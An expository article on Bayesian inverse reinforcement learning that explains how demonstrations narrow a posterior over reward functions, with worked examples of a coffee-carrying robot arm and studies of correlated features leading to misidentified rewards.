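# How demonstrations narrow down a reward function: ambiguity, correlated features and posterior concentration

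## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function, also called an objective, assigns a number to each state of the world or each action, with higher numbers for what the actor wants more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing a reward function is often hard, but people who cannot put their wishes into numbers can usually still show what they want. A reward function also carries over to new surroundings better than a copy of someone's movements. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most compact and transferable description of a task, because a machine that has it can make a new plan when the environment changes.

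Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table by carrying a cup past a laptop and a bystander sitting beside it, keeping well away from both. The demonstrator may be protecting the laptop from spills, or may think the bystander would dislike having a hot cup pass so close. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use almost the same task in *Masked IRL*, where an arm delivers a mug past a laptop and a person. They observe that one demonstration can fit several explanations, including a mere liking for curved paths. Their simulated users care about five properties of the motion, and each user wants more of a property, wants less of it or is indifferent, which gives 242 different preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) sets a similar problem with eight candidate properties, including the distances to an apple, a bowl and a fork.

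### States, values and weights

The usual model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the scene at one moment: the positions of the arm, the laptop and the bystander, for instance, which Hwang and colleagues encode in 19 numbers. An action a is a single move, and a table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each next state. A policy π assigns an action to every state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The value of a policy in a state is the total discounted reward that the actor can expect from there on:

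V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Someone who always acts as well as possible picks an action with the highest Q\* in every state. A demonstration is a recorded action or sequence of actions by someone the learner assumes is pursuing the reward, and D stands for all the demonstrations so far.

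A separate reward for every state would leave far too many numbers to infer. Much of the work on IRL therefore describes a state by its features, which are measured properties such as the distance to the laptop, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values and w is the list of reward weights, which determine how much each feature matters and in which direction. Inferring the reward now means inferring w. This is convenient, but no choice of weights can express a preference about something that isn't among the features.

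### Why a single answer will not do

Lecture slides from McGill (2024) trace the question to control engineering in 1964, when Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control and solved it for systems with one input. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first formulation for Markov decision processes. They treated ambiguity as a central problem, since any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

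A short derivation explains why the set is so large. A policy is optimal if, in every state, what follows the chosen action is worth at least as much as what would follow any other action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, works through the algebra. When the reward depends on the state alone, it is the same whichever action the actor takes, so it drops out of the comparison and only the values of the next states remain. Those values are themselves a linear function of the reward. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrated policy, P_a for the matrix under some alternative action a, and I for the identity matrix. The condition becomes

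(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every alternative a.

The demonstrated policy is optimal under R = 0, because every policy then earns the same reward. If it is optimal under some R, it is also optimal under ten times R, and if it is optimal under two reward functions, it is optimal under their sum. A whole cone of reward functions therefore fits the demonstrated policy, even when the learner knows that policy completely and the demonstrator never errs.

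Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding rules for choosing one reward from the set. They preferred rewards that separate the demonstrated policy as sharply as possible from other policies and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. These are sensible tie-breakers, but they don't measure how many other rewards scored nearly as well.

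Ramachandran and Amir instead kept the candidate reward functions. In their four-state example, at least three kinds of reward, each high in a different state, account for the same policy, and they concluded that the answer should be a probability distribution over reward functions. They also proved that the earlier method is a special case of theirs. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the earlier method's tie-breaking rule amounts to assuming a prior that puts most rewards near zero, and the method returns the most probable reward function under that prior.

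### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model

The distribution comes from Bayes' rule:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R).

The prior, P(R), is the probability of a reward function R before any demonstration. It may be uniform, or favour rewards with a few high peaks if the task is to reach a goal. The likelihood, P(D|R), is the probability that someone with reward R would have behaved as the demonstrator did. The posterior, P(R|D), is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled so that it sums to one over all reward functions.

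The likelihood needs a theory of how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the model to Luce's axiom of choice in mathematical psychology, under which people pick an option with probability proportional to its desirability; the Boltzmann model follows if desirability is the exponential of reward. IRL uses it in two forms. Ramachandran and Amir apply it to single actions:

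P(a|s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward (and is not, say, exploring) and follows a policy that does not change over time. The likelihood of a whole record is then the product over its steps. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the model to whole trajectories τ:

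P(τ|w) = exp(β w·f(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(β w·f(τ′)),

where f(τ) is the sum of the feature values along the path and τ′ runs over all the paths that the demonstrator could have taken.

The two forms can assign different probabilities to the same route. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, one of which branches off at the first junction while the other two share a road and split later. The trajectory form gives each route a probability of one third. The action form gives the first route one half and the others a quarter each, because it divides probability among the options at each junction in turn. On GPS records of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the trajectory form predicted routes that overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the action form. Ziebart and colleagues report that this small difference is statistically significant.

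The constant β (written α or c in other texts) measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At β = 0, every option is equally likely whatever the reward, so demonstrations carry no information about it. As β grows, the model approaches a demonstrator who never makes a mistake, and a single choice can nearly rule out a reward function. In the trajectory form, β and w appear only as a product, so the learner cannot distinguish strong preferences from reliable choosing. Ziebart and colleagues leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the size of the weights determine how reliably the demonstrator chooses.

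In the cup example, suppose the demonstrator has two routes. The direct route takes six steps, two of them close to both the laptop and the bystander. The detour takes eight steps and stays clear of both. The features are the number of steps, the number of steps near the laptop and the number of steps near the bystander. Three candidate objectives start out equally probable, β is 1, there is no discounting, and the demonstrator takes the detour.

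| Candidate objective | Weights (steps, laptop, bystander) | Reward, direct route | Reward, detour | Likelihood of detour | Posterior after one detour | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the laptop | −1, −2, 0 | −10 | −8 | 0.88 | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| Spare the bystander | −1, 0, −2 | −10 | −8 | 0.88 | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| Hurry | −1, 0, 0 | −6 | −8 | 0.12 | 6.3% | 0.9% |

One detour makes haste an unlikely motive, and a second nearly rules it out. With β = 3, a single detour would have reduced the probability of haste to about 0.1%. Neither the second detour nor a higher β helps show whether the motive involves the laptop or the bystander.

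### Computing the posterior

A table is enough for three candidates, but real problems have a continuum of weight vectors, and the constant that makes the posterior sum to one is too hard to calculate. Researchers therefore draw samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts at a random reward vector and proposes a small step to a neighbouring one. If the neighbour has a higher posterior density, the algorithm moves there. If the density is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the neighbour's density to the current one, and otherwise stays put. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. After many steps, the share of time the walk has spent in any region approximates that region's posterior probability. The slowest part is finding Q\* for each proposed reward, which means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir reduce this work by keeping the current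 best policy and repairing it only when a step makes it suboptimal. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, walk through the space of Q-values instead and compute the reward from those, which takes far less computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the walk by fitting a distribution from a family chosen in advance. The choice of family matters because a family with a single peak cannot represent a posterior that is split between the laptop and the bystander.

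A learner that has to act may need a single reward function, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning for the posterior mean gives the smallest expected loss. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) reports Choi and Kim's objection that the mean includes many rewards that fit the demonstrations badly, so the best policy for it may contradict what the demonstrator did. Choi and Kim recommend the most probable reward instead. In the cup example, the mean puts a weight of about −0.94 on both the laptop and the bystander, which matches none of the three candidates, while there is a tie for the most probable reward. The choice matters little once nearly all the probability lies on very similar reward functions, because the mean and the most probable reward are then almost the same.

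### How wide is a posterior?

A posterior is concentrated when nearly all its probability lies on very similar reward functions, and diffuse when substantially different ones also have appreciable probability. Three measures of concentration are in use, and the same posterior can count as concentrated on one and diffuse on another.

Entropy, −Σ P(R|D) log P(R|D), is the general measure of uncertainty in a distribution. For the three candidates, it starts at 1.58 bits and drops to 1.28 after one detour and 1.07 after two. It never falls below 1 bit, however many detours follow, because 1 bit is the entropy of two equally likely candidates, here laptop and bystander.

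The log-determinant of the covariance matrix is a suitable measure of uncertainty for continuous weights. The covariance matrix records how much each weight varies across the posterior and how the weights vary together. Its determinant is proportional to the square of the volume that the plausible weights occupy. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) posterior, half the log-determinant equals the entropy up to a fixed term. However, the volume can shrink greatly while one direction remains uncertain. If there are ten weights and the variance shrinks a hundredfold in nine directions, the log-determinant falls by about 41, but the tenth direction, which might be the one that trades off the laptop against the bystander, is exactly as uncertain as before.

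One way to measure uncertainty about the reward is by the regret it could cause. Regret is the value lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the best one. Because the true reward is unknown, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample many rewards from the posterior, compute the learned policy's regret under each, and take a high percentile of the results, such as the 95th. This measure ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect what the machine should do. In one of their examples, a grid of coloured cells, a method that targets uncertainty about actions places the second demonstration next to a blue area that the agent cannot avoid from that side anyway, while their method places it next to a yellow cell.

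Regret depends on where the arm will work. In the original scene, the arm loses nothing by taking the detour, whether the laptop or the bystander was the reason for it. If the laptop is on the other side of the table instead, one six-step route takes two steps beside the laptop and another takes two beside the bystander. Whichever of these routes the arm picks, it has a nearly even chance of losing 4 units of reward. The posterior is equally diffuse in both scenes, but this leads to expected regret only in the second.

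### Three sources of doubt

A learner can be unsure, or confident but wrong, for reasons that need different remedies. The simplest reason is that it has seen too little. People choose imperfectly, so one detour might be a mistake. More observations of the same kind are enough to fix this, which is how the probability of haste fell from 6.3% to 0.9%.

Another is that the learner cannot distinguish two rewards, however many observations it has. Sparing the laptop and sparing the bystander give the detour the same likelihood, so even a thousand detours past the same table would not favour either reward. Features that rise and fall together cause this problem in a particular set of scenes, but some pairs of rewards predict the same behaviour in every scene the learner could observe.

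The learner's assumptions about the demonstrator may also be wrong. Bobu and colleagues tested the Boltzmann model in a browser study with 80 participants. In one group, which chose between two equally short paths on either side of an obstacle, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same picture with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model treats every path as a separate option, so it predicted that only 23% of this second group would go left, but 41% did. Although this group had only 37 people, the difference was statistically significant. A learner using the Boltzmann model would conclude from the 41% that people find the left path about twice as desirable as any single path on the right, a preference that the first group had not shown. Data from more participants would have made the learner more confident in that conclusion.

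There are three views of how further demonstrations affect the posterior over rewards. On the first, they narrow it, because each adds evidence and the rewards that fit badly lose probability. On the second, they narrow it only if conditions vary, because repeated demonstrations in the same conditions can never distinguish between some rewards. On the third, they can narrow it around the wrong reward if the learner has a false model of the demonstrator.

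## How correlated features make several objectives fit the same demonstrations

In the cup example, the laptop and bystander features were equal on each route, so no number of detours could distinguish the two objectives. Few real features match exactly, but many rise and fall together, so the learner needs far more demonstrations to find out which of them matters.

### Information comes from variation

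Fisher information, the average curvature of the log-likelihood, measures how much the learner can expect to find out about the reward weights from one demonstration. The higher the curvature, the more a small error in the weights reduces the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the curvature is zero, the wrong weights fit the demonstrations as well as the right ones.

Under the trajectory form of the Boltzmann model, the log-likelihood of a path τ is

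log P(τ|w) = β w·f(τ) − log Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·f(τ′)) over all the paths the demonstrator could have taken. Its derivative with respect to w is β(f(τ) − E_w[f]), the features of the demonstrated path minus the average features that the model predicts. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this difference, with β set to 1, as the gradient for fitting the weights: the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of than the model predicts. A second derivative removes f(τ), which appeared only as a linear term. The information in one demonstration is therefore

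I(w) = β² Cov_w(f),

the covariance of the features over the available paths, each weighted by its probability under w. *Learning Maximum Entropy Models from finite size datasets* (2015) notes the same identity for maximum-entropy models in general, the family to which the trajectory form belongs.

This matrix gives the amount of information along every direction in which the weights could change, which is β² times the variance of the matching combination of features. For the direction that raises the laptop's weight and lowers the bystander's by the same amount, that combination is the laptop feature minus the bystander feature. If this difference is the same on every available path, its variance is zero, so a demonstration contains no information about that direction, whatever the value of β.

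The cup example has three weights but only two routes. The direct route has two fewer steps than the detour, but two more steps near the laptop and two more near the bystander, so the choice depends on the weights only through −2w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃. This sum is −2 for sparing the laptop, −2 for sparing the bystander and +2 for hurrying. The weights can change in two independent ways without changing the sum, and the learner can't detect either change from this scene. In general, a scene with m available paths can inform the learner about at most m − 1 independent directions in weight space.

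Demonstrations can reveal a preference about a feature only if that feature varied among the paths the demonstrator could have taken, even if it hardly varies in the recordings. Someone who could have passed the laptop at any distance but always stays half a metre away reveals a preference by being consistent. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a method that assumes the person has consistently optimised the features that vary little across demonstrations, and the robot asks about those that vary widely. But a feature that was the same on every available path also looks consistent in the recordings, although the demonstrator had no choice about it.

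### Two correlated features, worked through

Suppose the first feature is closeness to the laptop and the second is closeness to the person. Both are scaled to have variance 1 over the available paths, and their correlation is r. Suppose also that β is 1 and that each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

The covariance matrix of the features has ones on its diagonal and r in the other two places. It treats two directions separately: the sum of the weights, (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and their difference, (w₁ − w₂)/√2. (The √2 gives both directions unit length.) One demonstration contributes information of 1 + r about the sum and 1 − r about the difference. For a normal distribution, information adds to the precision, which is one divided by the variance and which starts at 1 in both directions. After n demonstrations, the posterior variances are

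sum: 1 / (1 + n(1 + r)),

difference: 1 / (1 + n(1 − r)).

These formulas use the information at w = 0, where every path is equally likely, and treat it as constant. With large weights, the demonstrator takes the best few paths nearly every time, so the features vary less under the model and each demonstration usually contributes less information.

| Correlation r | Variance of the sum after 10 demonstrations | Variance of the difference after 10 | Demonstrations needed for the difference to match the sum |
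|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.167 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.053 | 0.333 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.667 | 390 |
| 0.99 | 0.048 | 0.909 | 1,990 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 1 | never |

With r = 0.95, ten demonstrations reduce the variance of the sum from 1 to 0.049, but that of the difference only to 0.667. Reducing the variance of the difference to 0.049 takes 390 demonstrations, or 39 times as many. This ratio is (1 + r)/(1 − r), so it grows without limit as r approaches 1. The log-determinant of the covariance matrix does not show this gap. It falls by 3.4 over the ten demonstrations, and 3.0 of that comes from the sum.

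The posterior is now a long, narrow ridge. Suppose the ten demonstrations put w₁ + w₂ close to −2 and happen to favour neither feature. Then "avoid the laptop" (−2, 0), "avoid the person" (0, −2) and "avoid both" (−1, −1) all lie on the ridge. The probability density is highest at "avoid both", but at the other two it is still 22% as high. The two weights have a correlation of about −0.86, so any evidence that the person matters less would be evidence that the laptop matters more. After 390 demonstrations that still favour neither feature, the density at the two single-feature objectives would be about a billionth of that at "avoid both".

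With r = 1, the variance of the difference stays at 1 however many demonstrations follow. The two single-feature objectives each have 37% of the density of "avoid both", just as they did under the prior. The demonstrations can't rule out stranger objectives either. The point (−3, 1) represents someone who strongly avoids the laptop and rather likes carrying hot coffee past people. It predicts the same paths as the other three objectives, so only the prior makes it less likely than they are.

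This failure does not depend on the approximation at w = 0, and a demonstrator with stronger preferences would not reveal the difference. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that two weight vectors lead to the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ along a direction in which the expected loss has no curvature, and that these directions are the same whatever the true weights are. At r = 0.99 the learner needs many more demonstrations, but still a finite number, and theorems about long-run posterior concentration still apply, whereas at r = 1 those theorems apply only to the sum. Changing the scene may break a correlation of this kind, but some other ambiguities remain even when the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy.

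### The laptop and the person with real demonstrators

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports almost exactly this experiment. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. They were told to keep the cup away from their bodies. The learner used the trajectory form of the Boltzmann model with a uniform prior and approximated the sum over all paths with 1,500 sampled trajectories. Its three features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. It inferred β along with the weights, to measure how well each candidate objective explained the demonstrations.

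In one arrangement, none of the candidate objectives explained the demonstrations well, and the posterior stayed spread over all of them at the lowest values of β. The researchers then had the participants start from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person now also stayed well away from the laptop, and the learner inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that the objective was to avoid the laptop. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and one of these paths left the posterior spread out. When the learner combined all twelve demonstrations, the posterior slightly favored the laptop objective, at a low β.

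The learner in this study had no feature for the distance to the person, so the true objective was not among its candidates. Correlation therefore led to an error rather than the doubt it produced in the two-feature calculation. If Bobu and colleagues had included the missing feature, the paths that avoided both the person and the laptop would have fit both explanations, and only the paths that ignored the laptop would have distinguished between them.

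A correlated object can cause the same trouble as a correlated person. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a harmless cup beside a laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid. They trained four models on traces, motions that start where the unwanted feature is strong and end where it is weak. They varied the number of traces and repeated each test with five random seeds. With traces of robot motion, none of the models tied the cost to the laptop; all of them marked the area where the laptop and the cup had first stood. The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop away from it. With those traces, one model learned a cost close to the true one, two marked too wide an area, and the fourth still failed to connect the cost with the laptop. The researchers made all the traces themselves, and the models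 output a single learned feature, so the experiment does not directly measure how wide a posterior would have been, but it suggests that more robot motion past the same two objects helped little.

### Features that stay constant until deployment

If a feature has the same value on every available path, demonstrations contain no information about its weight. This does no harm until the feature varies, as it does in an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). A designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the function on maps that contain only those kinds of terrain, but the robot then operates on a map with lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the maps without it, so the robot cannot infer what the designer thinks of lava from the weight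 in the written reward function.

Their learner has a written reward function where other learners have demonstrations, but it treats that function as evidence in much the same way. It assumes that the designer is more likely to write down weights w̃ if a robot that follows them behaves well in the training world, as judged by the true weights w*:

P(w̃|w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature total of a robot that follows w̃ in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Making these probabilities sum to one means adding up over every reward function the designer might have written, which is rarely feasible. One of the paper's two approximations adds up over paths instead. The posterior is then the same as if the robot had watched β demonstrations whose features averaged φ̃. In the two-feature calculation, β would take the place of n. More trust in the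 designer narrows the posterior for dirt and grass and leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as it was under the prior.

In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used this posterior and planned cautiously entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This was also true in a harder version with no lava feature, only 50 raw sensor readings per cell. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the cautious ones because inference from already classified terrain made it harder to find both the right weights and the uncertainty about them.

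A second test used correlated features. The robot had two sensors that identified the terrain equally well in training, so weights on the first sensor explained the written reward as well as weights on the second. On the test map, the first sensor registered lava as grass, and the second registered it as the target. A robot that relied on the second sensor could head for the lava. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

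The posterior alone does not produce this caution. A robot that maximises expected reward plans with the mean weights, so if the prior for lava's weight is centred on zero, the robot treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample many weight vectors from the posterior and score each cell by the lowest reward it gets under any of them.

The same worst-case rule works for the coffee arm. In the scene with the laptop on the other side of the table, either six-step route had a nearly even chance of losing 4 units of reward. An eight-step detour that avoids both the laptop and the bystander would lose 2 units whichever objective is true. The expected losses are almost the same, but the rule chooses the detour because its worst possible loss is smaller. The rule's weakness is that it avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as the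 giant pot of gold in the paper's example.

### More data with the same correlations

Most of the larger experiments on correlated features use stated preferences or copied behaviour rather than rewards inferred from demonstrations. The same mathematics applies to preferences, because a person who compares two trajectories is choosing from a menu of two. The information in the answer is β²p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the vector of differences between the trajectories' features and p is the probability that the person prefers the first. If the difference in the laptop feature equals the difference in the person feature in every pair, no number of comparisons can separate the two features' effects on the reward.

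Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much additional comparisons help when the data contain misleading correlations. Their simulated tasks included moving a robot arm to a point (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. They recorded trajectories from a policy that already performed well, varying how often it acted at random from never to always. They then used the true reward function to label the better trajectory in each pair, trained a neural network to learn a reward from these labels, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table shows the new policy's success rate, averaged over three seeds.

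| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 39.7% | 64.7% | 33.0% | 86.0% |

With the largest data set, the learned rewards for the first three tasks ranked pairs of unseen trajectories correctly between 93% and 98% of the time, but still scored the failing policies above the successful ones. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth rises and falls with the absolute distance. The network learned to reward the signed distance, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In Reacher, high rewards in the data were correlated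 with slightly faster rotation, and the arm learned to spin. A fifth task, landing a spacecraft, has no measure of success, but its policies also did far worse under the true reward at every data size.

HalfCheetah is the exception, although this is not visible in its success rates. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward gave 1,608 points to the poor policy trained on it and 1,101 to the expert's. With 7,140 comparisons the two scores were almost level, and with 52,326 the expert scored higher, by 816 to 191. The reward had improved, and Tien and colleagues attribute the poor final policy to the training that followed. They think the reward improved because the task is simple. Its true reward depends on essentially one feature, forward speed, which the network could observe directly.

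The comparisons in this study were less varied than one would expect from their number. They were all the possible pairs from 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, so a 67-fold increase in comparisons came from an eightfold increase in trajectories, all made in the same way. The correlations between features therefore probably changed little, which would account for the small gains in Reacher. The network had also failed to build a complicated feature from simpler ones, since success at scratching rose sharply once the researchers added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. In Reacher, removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the policy and slightly improved accuracy on unseen comparisons, so the data did contain some evidence against the false explanation, as they would with r = 0.95. The network returned one reward function with no measure of uncertainty, so we cannot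 tell from this study whether a Bayesian learner would have been equally confident.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built misleading cues into six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes still when it stops, so still water predicts success on trajectories that end at the goal. In two others, the goal is usually in one place during training, and in the last, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow. These position and colour cues held in 90% of training cases but were uninformative in the tests.

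The results varied widely between random seeds. On a task in which the agent has to cross a row of lava, the standard method earned an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83 over five seeds. Chen and colleagues found that the number of runs that learned to pursue the false goal mattered most. One would expect this from a method that returns a single reward when several fit the demonstrations, because chance decides which one it finds. Their own method, which chooses informative trajectories and sorts them into a complete ranking, averaged 17.65 with a standard deviation of 1.97, although they describe the statistical evidence for its advantage as not particularly strong. Similar confusion occurs in the reward models used to train language models. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a response's length or style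 can affect its predicted reward without affecting its true quality.

Robots that copy behaviour without inferring a reward face a version of the same problem, which Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) explain with linear algebra in *CIVIL*. Suppose the demonstrated actions are U = XW*, where each row of X lists what the robot observed at one moment and W* contains the weights behind the person's actions. If the null space of X contains a non-zero V, meaning that XV = 0, then W* + V also reproduces every demonstrated action. The two sets of weights lead to different actions in a new scene if its observations don't satisfy the same equation.

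Their example is a cup that always stands next to a bowl in the demonstrations. The two features are how far the cup and the bowl have each shifted from their usual positions, and the gripper is meant to follow the cup. The correct weights are 1 for the cup and 0 for the bowl, but weights of 0 and 1, or ½ and ½, fit the demonstrations equally well. If someone then moves the cup 10 cm and leaves the bowl where it is, robots with these three sets of weights move their grippers 10 cm, 0 cm and 5 cm, respectively.

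Dai and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that any non-zero correlation creates a null space. With two features, only a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 does. With r = 0.95 and perfectly consistent demonstrations, ordinary least squares would recover the true weights. With noisy demonstrations, the variance of the estimated difference between the weights is proportional to 1/(n(1 − r)), as it is in the reward calculation when n is large. The argument about correlated inputs therefore carries over from policies to rewards, but the remedy may not, because a policy can fail in a new scene for reasons unrelated to what the person wanted.

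*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that pulls a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book is lying on top, vertically. The training set contained both motions equally often, but each appeared more often with one background colour. Against the white background, which appeared more often with horizontal pulls, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should not have, and it succeeded in 44% of attempts. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible for the failures and rebalanced the training set, success rose to 84%. The robot's policy was trained to imitate the demonstrations, not to infer a reward, so these figures don't measure the width of a posterior over rewards.

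### What the prior decides

When two features are perfectly correlated, the demonstrations determine only the sum of their weights, and how that sum is divided between them depends on the prior. For example, consider a prior in which each feature independently has some probability of mattering. Suppose "avoid the laptop", "avoid the person" and "avoid both" fit the demonstrations equally well, and the demonstrations rule out the possibility that neither feature matters.

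| Prior chance that each feature matters | Avoid the laptop | Avoid the person | Avoid both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (sparse prior) | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% (spread-out prior) | 9% | 9% | 82% |

The data are the same in every row. With a sparse prior, under which most weights are probably zero, we become nearly certain that only one feature matters but can't tell which one. With a spread-out prior, we become fairly confident that both matter. The normal prior in the two-feature calculation is also spread out. It gives higher probability density to weights with a smaller sum of squares. If w₁ + w₂ must equal −2, that sum is 2 for "avoid both" and 4 for either feature alone.

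The Laplace distribution, another popular sparse prior, penalises the absolute sizes of the weights. In this example it favours none of the three objectives, because the absolute sizes add up to 2 for each. A small change in units breaks the tie. If the designer rescales the laptop feature so that its values are 10% larger, the condition becomes 1.1w₁ + w₂ = −2, and the most probable weights are −1.82 for the laptop and exactly 0 for the person. Under the normal prior, the most probable weights barely change, to −1.00 and −0.90. A learner that used the Laplace prior and reported only the most probable weights would give the person zero weight only because of the scale on which someone chose to measure closeness.

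*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) observes that researchers have commonly responded to ambiguity by adding assumptions until the data single out one reward function. Ng and Russell's preference for sparse rewards is an early example. Some of these assumptions are well motivated. Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's height, speed and distance from the edge of the table, mostly by accident. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) therefore assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. Its learner infers which feature that is and updates only that feature's weight, whereas the alternative rule updates all the weights together. Ngui and colleagues cite earlier work in which updating only the feature that changed most reduced unintended learning. The assumption suits corrections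 by hand, because someone can correct another feature a moment later. It suits the coffee demonstrator less well, who may well intend a single detour to protect both the laptop and the person.

More demonstrations weaken the prior's influence only in directions they give information about. With r = 0.95, the prior supplies two-thirds of the precision of the difference after 10 demonstrations and about 5% after 390. With r = 1, the prior supplies all of the precision, however many demonstrations there are. A narrow posterior is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrations were informative. If the prior variance of the difference had been 0.049, the learner would have been as sure about the laptop and the person before any demonstrations as it was after 390 in the calculation above. The ratio of posterior to prior variance in each direction shows how much the demonstrations contributed,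 and a ratio close to 1 means they contributed almost nothing in that direction.

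## The view that more demonstrations concentrate the posterior

Features in real scenes rarely have a correlation of exactly 1. Even at r = 0.95 or 0.99, each demonstration contains a little evidence about which feature matters, and this evidence accumulates. This is the main reason to think that ambiguity is mostly a shortage of data. If two objectives lead to different behaviour, even if one makes a detour only slightly more likely than the other, enough demonstrations will separate them. The learner needs no advance information about which objectives it might confuse, and its prior has less influence as demonstrations accumulate. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, expect a good reward learner to behave this way, with a posterior that concentrates around the true reward function as demonstrations arrive.

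### How the evidence adds up

The argument starts from independence, which already makes the likelihood of a record a product over its actions. As *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, the full probability of the record also includes the chances of the environment's transitions, but these are the same under every reward function and cancel out of the posterior. If whole demonstrations d₁, …, d_n are independent too, Bayes' rule for two candidate rewards turns into a sum:

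log [P(R₁|D) / P(R₂|D)] = log [P(R₁) / P(R₂)] + Σᵢ log [P(dᵢ|R₁) / P(dᵢ|R₂)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds between the two rewards. Each demonstration adds one term, which is positive if the demonstration is more probable under R₁ and negative if it is more probable under R₂. In the cup example, every detour adds 2 to the log-odds of sparing the laptop over hurrying, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but it adds nothing to the log-odds of sparing the laptop over sparing the bystander.

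Suppose that R₁ is the demonstrator's real objective. The average size of a term is then the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(R₁‖R₂) = Σ_d P(d|R₁) log [P(d|R₁) / P(d|R₂)],

where the sum runs over everything the demonstrator might have done. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two rewards give every possible demonstration the same probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. By the law of large numbers, the log-odds after n demonstrations are roughly n times the divergence, so the odds themselves grow exponentially. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log-odds of about 3.

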